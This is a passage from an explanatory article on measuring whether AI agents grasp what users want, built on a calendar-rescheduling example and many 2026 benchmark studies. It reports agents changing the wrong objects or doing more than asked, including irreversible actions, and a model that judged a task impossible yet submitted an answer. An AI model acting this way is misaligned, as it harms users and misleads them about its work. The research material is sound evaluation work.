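Lahiri describes the participants in TiCoder's user study as 15 professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant completed three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task came with the same five programs, one of them correct, and participants had to decide which, if any, was right.

| Assistant | Correct decisions | Mental effort (0–100) | Average time |
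|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| First asks for the output of two tests | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced participants' reported effort, but the differences in time were not significant.

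The participants made more mistakes when they had to supply the output themselves than when they judged one TiCoder showed them. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1,2,4,6] accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. But on another task, participants rejected two wrong outputs that TiCoder showed them, so they weren't always agreeing with it. These mistakes matter because one wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

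The study was small, and the conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose three short tasks, fixed the wording of the requests, and made sure each set of tests would eliminate at least one of the five programs. They also gave participants the tasks and answered questions about them, so the results show that tests help people recognise a program that fits a known goal, but not that tests reveal wishes the user hasn't yet put into words.

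### Which mistakes the tests include

A completeness score depends on which mistakes the evaluator thought of. If every altered output in the remove-duplicates example had contained the number 2, specification B would have scored 100% instead of 20%.

Endres and colleagues found that natural mistakes are harder to catch than deliberate ones. They collected faulty programs that GPT-3.5 had written while trying to get the task right, and added others in which it had made errors on request. They then asked GPT-4 for simple conditions. The sound ones rejected an average of 52% of all the faulty programs, but only 40% of those with natural mistakes. Almost half of the conditions in a sample checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and these checks caught only 14% of the natural mistakes. Maya's altered calendars should therefore include scheduling mistakes that have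 happened to her.

When the AI writes the tests also matters. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied tests that language models wrote for faulty programs. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to detect, which partly explains why even the independent tests caught so few.

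*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with formal specifications for C programs. When models saw both the requirement and a faulty program, some of their specifications were too weak to exclude the fault, and others described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended. The faulty program then passed verification. An agent should therefore commit to its tests before it writes the program or drafts the calendar.

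### Beyond small programs

Much of this evidence comes from functions a few lines long. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. They counted a set of conditions as complete only if it was sound and rejected every faulty version of the function. GPT-5's conditions were sound 48% of the time and complete 26% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 63% and 21%. Newer models may do better on both.

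When Claude saw only the code, the share of complete conditions fell from 39% for functions under 20 lines to 8% for those with 40 lines or more. Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 cases in which sound conditions had missed a fault. In 78% of them, the conditions were too vague about the value the function should return. In a separate sample of 50 unsound sets of conditions, 34% failed because the model had required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported.

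These scores don't depend much on which faulty programs are used. Removing half of the faults written by a language model changed the average completeness by less than 4%. But the benchmark treats the existing program as correct, so it measures whether a model can describe what the program does, which may differ from what its developers wanted.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies an idea like TiCoder's to formal conditions. Its system, Monty, writes several formal versions of one sentence and tests them against the existing code. It keeps the most plausible version that the code satisfies and the most plausible one that the code violates, then shows the user a case where the two differ. On one set of tasks, this raised the share of returned conditions that were correct from 75% to 91.6%. The user was simulated and, as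 in TiCoder's larger test, already had the right answer.

Dai and colleagues try to check specifications without involving the user. A model writes the specification in two formal languages with different structures, and the system accepts it only if software can prove that the two versions are equivalent. On one benchmark, this method accepted a specification for 30% of tasks, compared with 73% for a majority vote among the model's attempts. The specifications it accepted were correct more often than those chosen by majority vote, but still only 48% to 76% of the time, depending on the model.

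The method may be more useful when the two versions disagree. One task was to decide whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first, but the description didn't cover an empty second word. In one formal language, eight of the model's ten specifications required the answer "false" for that case. In the other, all ten required "true". An evaluator who looked at only one language would have thought the request was clear. Comparing the two produced a precise question that only the user could answer.

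### Intent that is hard to formalise

Lahiri points out that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Tests can show that a specification conflicts with the user's answers, but the user can get those answers wrong, as with any approval. Lahiri also lists several kinds of software that are still hard to specify, including programs that do several things at once or change data elsewhere.

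Maya's finished calendar shows that the client call moved, but not whether the client agreed beforehand. To check this, the evaluator needs a record of when the client replied and when the agent made the change.

Tone is even harder to specify. Suppose Maya wants the message to the client to sound apologetic without making the call seem unimportant. The agent could require fewer than 80 words and the word "sorry". This specification would be incomplete and unsound, because a cold message could meet both conditions and a warm one that says "I apologise" would fail. Discretion is also hard to specify, because no list of forbidden words covers every way to hint at why Maya is in London.

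When the agent can't formalise a requirement, the evaluator can have it predict which of several drafts Maya would send. The evaluator should also report how many requirements the formal conditions cover, alongside the score for those conditions. If Maya has eight requirements and the agent can formalise only six, a perfect score on those six doesn't show whether it understood the other two, which concern the message to the client.

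## Rewording the request to see whether the answer changes

Every measure so far compares the agent's understanding with something that Maya, or somebody in her place, wrote down or confirmed. An evaluator without such a record can still test whether the agent responds to what she wants or only to her wording. The agent should make the same changes whether Maya writes "Move my Friday meetings to next week" or "Push Friday's meetings into next week", but different changes if she replaces "next week" with "next month".

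In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) turned this idea into a score. By their definition, a model understands intent if it gives the same answers with the same probabilities to requests with the same purpose, but not to requests with different purposes. In practice, they ignore differences an evaluator wouldn't care about, such as "three" versus "3".

### Three shares of the variation

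Suppose Maya asks how many minutes to set aside for a catch-up with a colleague, and then for a client call. She words each question in two ways and asks each version twice:

| Meeting | Wording | Answers (minutes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | First | 18, 26 | 22 |
| Catch-up | Second | 24, 32 | 28 |
| Client call | First | 28, 36 | 32 |
| Client call | Second | 34, 42 | 38 |

The overall average is 30 minutes, and the variance around it is 50. This variance has three parts:

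- Purpose: the averages for the two meetings are 25 and 35, each 5 minutes from the overall average, which contributes 5² = 25.
- Wording: the average for each wording is 3 minutes from the average for its meeting, which contributes 3² = 9.
- Residual: each answer is 4 minutes from the average for its wording, which contributes 4² = 16.

Purpose therefore accounts for 50% of the variance, wording for 18%, and the residual for 32%. Kunievsky and Evans call these shares intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU):

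IS = Var(E[v | I]) / Var(v)

AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] / Var(v)

MU = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v)

IS + AS + MU = 1

Here v is the answer, I is the purpose, p is one wording of that purpose, and E is the average. A model that understands the user should have a high IS and an AS close to zero. The right level of MU depends on the task, because some questions have many reasonable answers.

With only two answers per wording, the averages in this calculation would differ by chance, and the evaluator would mistake some of that noise for an effect of wording. Kunievsky and Evans fit a statistical model that corrects for this. They collected 25 answers per wording, but using only five hardly changed the average shares, so the test does not need many answers per wording.

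### Combining the shares

The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the part of the explained variation that comes from purpose:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

The Intent Comprehension Index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

Consider two invented models:

| Model | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
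| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Model B has the higher MVS because wording hardly affects its answers. But purpose doesn't affect them much either, so its index is only about half of model A's.

The index simplifies to 2 × IS / (1 + IS + AS), so wording has a fairly weak effect on it. The index is 0.50 if purpose and wording each account for half of the variation, and 0.67 if purpose accounts for half and the rest is random. A model of the first kind would be worse for Maya than that difference suggests, because her phrasing would matter as much as her purpose. An evaluator should therefore report all three shares alongside the index.

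### Results from five models

For a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions in each of five subjects: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question asks for a numerical estimate and has a blank that can be filled in 12 ways, each counted as a different purpose. One question asks how much energy an adult uses in an hour of a given activity, such as walking, cycling or typing.

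GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning was the same. From 500 versions of each question, the researchers chose the ten that differed most from one another. Three Llama models and two Gemma models answered each version 25 times, producing about 1.77 million answers.

Purpose accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the two small Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models. More parameters didn't always help, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models were more sensitive to wording, so the small ones had the higher MVS, as model B did.

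A model can fail in different ways on different questions. When the smallest Llama model estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour, its answers for mornings, evenings and weekends overlapped almost completely, and 93% of the variation was residual. On another question, about the hours a city's social planning department spends on event coordination each month, wording accounted for 69% of the variation. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours, while others mostly produced answers above 100.

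The size of the wording effect is less certain than that of the purpose effect. In two checks of the method, the average share for purpose was about 39% both times under the standard statistical model, but the share for wording was 16% in one and 27% in the other.

### What the index misses

An agent that misreads every wording the same way can score perfectly. Suppose Maya's agent always confuses Friday with Thursday. It would make the same wrong changes however she worded the request, and different wrong changes when she wanted something else, so its index could be 1. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they set out to measure consistency, not correctness.

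Studies that repeated identical requests have found that agents do make consistent mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents behaved consistently on 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, but 52 of those were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct but marked wrong because of their form, which leaves around 36 real errors. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that, on 21 of 94 questions, an agent gave the same wrong answer in most of its runs.

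Rewordings also omit whatever the user left out. No version of Maya's sentence mentions the budget review, so an agent that always moves it is not penalized. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that evaluators who know the right answers could mark each answer right or wrong, then divide up the variation in those marks. This would show whether errors vary with the purpose or with the wording, but it again requires a reference standard, and if an agent is always wrong, there is no variation to divide.

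The paraphrases are another source of error. Two people compared 200 of them with the originals, and one judged that 95% had kept the same intent, the other 91%. Between them they objected to 25 paraphrases, but both objected to only three. Choosing the ten most different versions may also favour those whose meaning has shifted. Because every model answered the same versions, comparisons between models are more reliable than the shares themselves.

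The share for purpose also depends on how much the right answers differ. For example, one question is about the average body mass index of 12 groups of people in the United States, including adults, college students and middle-aged adults. The true averages are probably close, so a little randomness in the answers could hide the differences between them.

The most important limitation for Maya is that these tasks require little inference about what the user wants. For example, someone who asks about the energy used in cycling has already named the activity. The study is good evidence that wording can change a model's estimates, but it doesn't show how well the models infer unstated requirements.

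### Comparing planned actions

Kunievsky and Evans propose extending the test to agents that use tools. For Maya, the evaluator could write five wordings that she accepts as equivalent and a few that change her purpose by replacing one word, such as "week" with "month". The agent would then draft its changes ten times for each wording, each time on a fresh copy of the calendar.

The evaluator should compare the resulting calendars and ignore differences Maya doesn't care about, such as 10:00 versus 10:30 on Tuesday. Comparing the agent's messages would be misleading. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the models had used the same tools in the same order.

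Yagubyan also scored how similar the runs were, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the details passed to them, such as names and dates. Agents succeeded 90% of the time when their tool sequences were more consistent and 61% of the time when the sequences were less consistent. Consistency in the details didn't predict success. That result probably doesn't apply to Maya's request, because moving the budget review and moving the team meeting use the same tool, and only the details differ.

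Many planned actions, such as the day to which a meeting moves, have no natural average. For these, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy instead of variance. Suppose all ten drafts from one wording move the budget review, but only five of the ten from another wording do. Across the 20 drafts, 75% move it, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropy is 0 bits within the first wording and 1 bit within the second, for an average of 0.5 bits. This average is the residual, which makes up 62% of the total. Wording accounts for the remaining 0.31 bits, or 38%. Purpose has no share because Maya's purpose stayed the same.

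Either kind of variation would show that the agent has no settled view on whether the review may move. The evaluator needs to look at the whole draft, because the first step may not reveal the problem. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared rewordings with layout changes, such as reordered sentences or added line breaks. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, rewordings changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than layout changes of similar size. In a further 1,800 runs, the agent's first action usually stayed the same after a rewording, but its reasoning drifted from the second step onwards. One small language model wrote the rewordings and another small model checked them, so some of the drift may reflect changes in meaning.

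In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave five paraphrases of each task to 15 models, ranging from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely, and the latest models generally improved only modestly.

Their score divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. This can hide a lot of inconsistency. An agent that solves 60 of 100 original tasks, and a partly different 60 after rewording, gets a perfect score. Maya would do better to compare the drafts from each wording directly.

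Wording may determine whether an agent notices that it needs more information. In a small pilot for *Read and Ignore* (2026), one agent given the original prompt said in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. With two rewordings that had the same meaning, it said so in 0% and 100% of runs. The pilot had only 80 runs in total, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, an evaluator who tests a single wording could reach the wrong conclusion about whether an agent asks for help.

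### Disagreement between sampled interpretations

An evaluator can also leave Maya's sentence unchanged and have the agent write several interpretations of it, then plan its next action under each one. In Yagubyan's tests, deliberately vague requests reduced consistency in the details from 0.72 to 0.52, so some of the variation between runs comes from the request itself. Sampling interpretations can help separate uncertainty about the request from the agent's other uncertainty.

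Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, split the uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

disagreement between interpretations = H(average plan) − average H(plan under each interpretation)

remaining uncertainty = average H(plan under each interpretation)

H is entropy, and each plan is a set of probabilities for the possible actions. Suppose Maya's agent considers two interpretations, "move everything" and "move only what can wait". If it would certainly move the budget review under the first and certainly leave it in place under the second, the average of the two plans gives each action a probability of one half and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each plan has zero entropy on its own, so the whole bit comes from disagreement between the plans, and the agent should ask Maya which she meant.

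Now suppose the agent is evenly split between Tuesday and Wednesday for the team meeting under both interpretations, because it hasn't checked when colleagues are free. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the interpretations don't disagree, so the agent should check the calendars instead of asking Maya.

Li and colleagues set a threshold for each part, using 240 labelled steps from other conversations. Their system asks the user if disagreement is too high, checks the available data if the remaining uncertainty is too high, and otherwise acts. On a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, it raised a small model's success rate from 17.4% to 28.2%. When the system could ask the user but not check the data, the rate was 25.2%.

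These results support asking and checking selectively. They are weaker evidence that disagreement identifies misunderstood requests, because the researchers measured completed tasks and part of the gain came from training a separate model to write better questions.

Another approach is to measure how much the interpretations differ, without looking at what the model would do under each. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that answers can be misleading. For example, "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British or the American series. A model that knows only the American date might give it for both, so its answers would agree even though the question is ambiguous. Answers can also disagree when the question is clear, because models are sensitive to wording.

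One method groups interpretations of a question by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. On average, it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers. Guessing would achieve 50%, so neither method is reliable enough to use alone to decide when an agent should ask. The main advantage of comparing interpretations was that the model had to generate between 4 and 26 times less text.

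For an agent, however, the planned actions matter too, because two interpretations of Maya's request may lead to the same calendar. The evaluator should therefore compare the drafts from each interpretation.

Agreement between the answers doesn't show that the request was clear. The same was true of agreement between TiCoder's candidate programs. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity a particular model can detect. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but a model with information about only one film can give the same answer to every rewording. On a set of ambiguous questions, larger models generally found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model found far fewer than existed.

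Similarly, Maya's agent could produce 50 interpretations without considering that the budget review might have a deadline. A colleague could add that interpretation to the list, and the evaluator could check whether the agent's draft changes. If it does, the agent can use the information, but adding it gives the agent a hint, just as a held-out case does.

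## Scoring what the agent asks about and what it assumes

When the reference standard is a complete request with items removed, an evaluator can also give the agent the shortened request and record whether it asks about each gap, states an assumption and carries on, or carries on without noticing. Unlike a held-out case, this test doesn't hint at what the agent should consider.

### Removing items from a complete task

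For Maya, the evaluator would first write out her request with all six requirements, then take these steps:

1. Give the agent the full version. If it fails, the task is too hard to reveal anything about understanding.
2. Remove an item, either by deleting it or by blurring it. "The budget review stays on Friday" might become "Leave anything important where it is".
3. Run the shortened version several times with no way to ask. If the agent still gets the item right, it can infer or guess it, so asking isn't necessary.
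4. Run the shortened version again with a way to ask, and record what the agent does.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated these steps for office work, programming and tool use, starting from tasks in three existing benchmarks. A language model splits each request into pieces. It then rates, as 0, 0.5 or 1, how badly the task would suffer without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it:

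priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The budget review might get 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and the updated invitations 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the budget review would be the better item to remove.

These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on every candidate. Of 233 shortened office tasks, agents always failed 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably filled in the missing information in 15. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks, which the researchers discarded. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" still makes sense without the age limit, and an agent that returns every user has fulfilled the shorter request.

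Discarding such cases makes the scores cleaner, but it would also discard Maya's request. An agent is unlikely to ask about the budget review, because "Move my Friday meetings to next week" makes sense without that exception. A benchmark that filters out requests like hers tends to exclude the omissions that are hardest to notice.

Making an item vague can do more harm than deleting it. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the item could make the gap easier to see. Evaluators should therefore report results for vague and deleted items separately.

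### Counting questions against missing items

Trinh and colleagues had people remove the items instead of a language model. HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half of them in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Together they contain 1,131 missing items of three kinds:

- Absent information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
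- Ambiguous requests (36%). A query covers "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that boundary differently.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

Each task has three to five of these items. Every item must be realistic and have one exact answer that the agent can't guess or find anywhere. Getting an item wrong must ruin the result. Independent reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds.

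The agent can ask a simulated person questions at any time. A language model compares each question with the list of missing items and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Measured against human labels, the model had 97% precision and 91% recall.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a missing item) and recall (the share of missing items those questions resolve). The agent that needs fifty questions to resolve four of five items scores 14.5% because its precision is 4/50, or 8%. If it had resolved the same four items with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

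The four models in the main experiment did poorly, each in its own way:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
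| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The share of tasks solved within three attempts is much lower than recall because one unresolved item is enough to fail a task. If a task has four missing items and the agent has an independent 50% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four about 6% of the time.

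Newer models already score higher on software tasks. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the missing items and solved 32% of the tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 had solved about 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, from 9% to 15%, and stayed at 39% on database queries. Recall can evidently double from one release to the next, so an evaluator should rerun the benchmark rather than rely on published figures for an older model.

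### How agents fail to ask

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without any sign of doubt. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, that column did not exist in the live database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most were too broad or didn't address the missing information.

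Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. When it had no way to ask questions, this happened in 9 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong objective or made something up. When it could ask, it still happened in 8 of 20. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can notice a gap without acting on it. An evaluator who reads only the agent's questions would miss that it had noticed the gap.

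Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a missing item and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of items it had found. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on tasks it had not seen. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

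This reward sets a fixed threshold for asking. In a task with four missing items, finding one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 15%. For Maya, the threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be, but here it doesn't. Every task in the benchmark is also missing something, so the results can't show whether the model learned not to ask when a request is complete. An evaluator can test this by including some complete requests and counting the questions the agent asks about them.

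### Gaps that appear only once work begins

In one experiment, Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks but not look at the database or its documentation. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because they are often visible in the request itself. The agent usually had to see the relevant data before it could notice the other gaps. For example, it can't ask which of seven rating columns counts as the "overall" rating until it has seen the columns.

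The result comes from one model and one kind of task, so the size of the drop may differ for others. But it means that no score based on the request alone can be very informative. An agent that asks nothing after reading Maya's sentence may be careless, or it may not yet know that a budget review exists.

An evaluator can raise that ceiling by letting the agent investigate, without changing anything, before scoring its questions. Maya's agent can open both calendars, read the invitations and draft the new times. A few gaps will still appear only after the agent acts. For example, someone has to write to the client to learn that the client is free only on Thursday evening, so the evaluator has to measure again later.

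### Wrong targets and excess scope

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do to a computer system when an instruction leaves something unspecified. They built 69 system-administration tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release, and based each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each task, for 2,208 requests in total. The system and the correct action stayed the same across versions, and only the wording changed, in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the object, and how much damage a mistake could do.

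A program compared the system before and after each run and looked for two faults. A wrong target means the agent changed the wrong object, as Maya's agent would if it moved her dentist appointment. Excess scope means it did more than the task needed, such as moving the whole weekly series instead of one meeting.

Across five combinations of model and software, agents committed at least one of these faults in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. How precisely the request identified the object mattered most. When it identified the object exactly, 68% of the runs with an action were correct and stayed within scope. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 9%, and the agent acted on a wrong target 75% of the time.

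Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread and would be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the harm of an error against the trouble of asking a question would have been much more cautious when the potential damage was greater.

Ji and colleagues used fairly small models and switched off all confirmation prompts, so their figures are better read as results of a stress test than as a forecast of accidents. The comparisons are more informative, and they show that whether an agent asks a question depends on both the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% inside Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, another program for running agents.

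How often an agent asks also depends on what it believes about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. The answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. Ask rates are therefore comparable between agents only if every agent gets the same description of the user.

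### Rules that nobody mentioned

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished finishing a task from respecting its constraints. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Testing five models in four agent programs, with three repeats, gave 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke none of its constraints.

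| What the request lacked | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints, agents finished as often as with the complete request, and every run that finished broke a rule. This result is partly built in, because Huang and colleagues removed the rules and then held the agents to them, though the agents had no way of knowing them. But it does show that a missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, which stops the work. When only a constraint is missing, the task still looks complete to the agent, as Maya's does.

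Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. Their questions got no reply in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Since agents succeed on about three-quarters of the complete tasks, the 3.2% figure implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

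Ji and colleagues saw something similar. Agents asked questions more often as the object of the request became vaguer, but hardly more often as the danger grew. They suggest that a missing object gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't suggest any particular question. If that is right, Maya's agent is more likely to ask which calendar she means than whether the client has to agree first, although the second mistake would be five times as bad for her.

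### Assumptions the agent states

In the studies described so far, a failed test or a broken rule reveals gaps in the agent's understanding, but a long written report offers no such signal. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web at length and write up what they find. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and compared their first queries with the final ones. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked limits on the topic (such as a time period or a population), 37% lacked technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

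Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three benchmarks and scored the reports against the original queries. Removing all three kinds lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The share of citations that supported the agent's claims did not change significantly, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

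They also classified how each agent handled the gaps. These are the shares of runs in which all three kinds of information were missing:

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
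| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

"Unaware" here means that the agent mentioned no gap in its reasoning or its report, so an agent that noticed a gap but didn't mention it would also be counted as unaware.

In three of the four conditions, the reports that stated assumptions lost more quality than the others, even though stating an assumption shows that the agent noticed the gap. One original query asked about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* forms to trap its prey. When the query was changed to say only "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

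This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. As Wen and colleagues point out, agents may mainly notice large gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong, and overlook small ones that hardly matter. A fair comparison would randomly assign the agent to ask, state an assumption, or proceed silently on the same set of requests.

The timing of a stated assumption also matters. A reader who finds the assumption in a finished report learns what went wrong. If Maya's agent writes "I assume that no meeting has to stay on Friday" and waits, that is a restatement, and she can correct it before the agent moves the review.

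### Requirements met without a question

Agents can also meet an unstated requirement without asking, for example by remembering it from an earlier task. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with five simulated professionals, who each work with the agent over 20 sessions. The tasks contain 524 requirements that aren't in the opening request. For each one, the benchmark records whether the agent met it unprompted, found it by asking a relevant question, or left the user to supply it. The agent's proactivity is the share of requirements that it met unprompted or found by asking.

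Proactivity ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4. Kimi still satisfied 61.6% of the checks on the finished work, close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%, because the simulated user always supplied whatever Kimi had missed. On legal handovers, scores averaged 84% for the finished work but only 38% for proactivity. An evaluator who looks only at the finished work can't tell how much the user had to specify.

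Memory accounts for some of this. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions on which a task depended, average proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points, while the score for the finished work fell by only 2.5. For Maya, this suggests testing the agent with the memory it will have in use. An agent that has handled three of her trips may already know that client calls need the client's agreement.

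However, the score gives full credit for any requirement the agent meets, even if the agent didn't notice there was a choice to make. The agent from the earlier example, whose habits suit Maya four times in five, would average about 80% without understanding her. The evaluator can reduce this problem by changing the requirement in half of the tests, so that a habit that fits one version fails the other.

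### Comparing scores for questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measure how quickly an agent closes the gaps as well as how many it closes. They took 750 programming problems and made three incomplete versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answers the agent's questions. The main scores are:

- Key question coverage: the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions address.
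- Missing premises recall: the share of missing conditions that the agent has clarified by the end of the conversation.
- Average turns to clarify: the average turn at which it clarified them, counting only those it did clarify.

The average number of turns is misleading by itself. If Maya's agent asks about the invitations in its first message and never asks about anything else, its average is a perfect 1. Li and colleagues therefore combine speed with recall:

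efficiency-adjusted recall = (1/n) Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

Here n is the number of missing items, and the sum covers those the agent clarified. An item counts as 1 if the agent clarifies it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The agent that asks only about the invitations scores 1/6, or 0.17. An agent that clarifies two of her six requirements in the first turn and two more in the third scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6 = 0.50.

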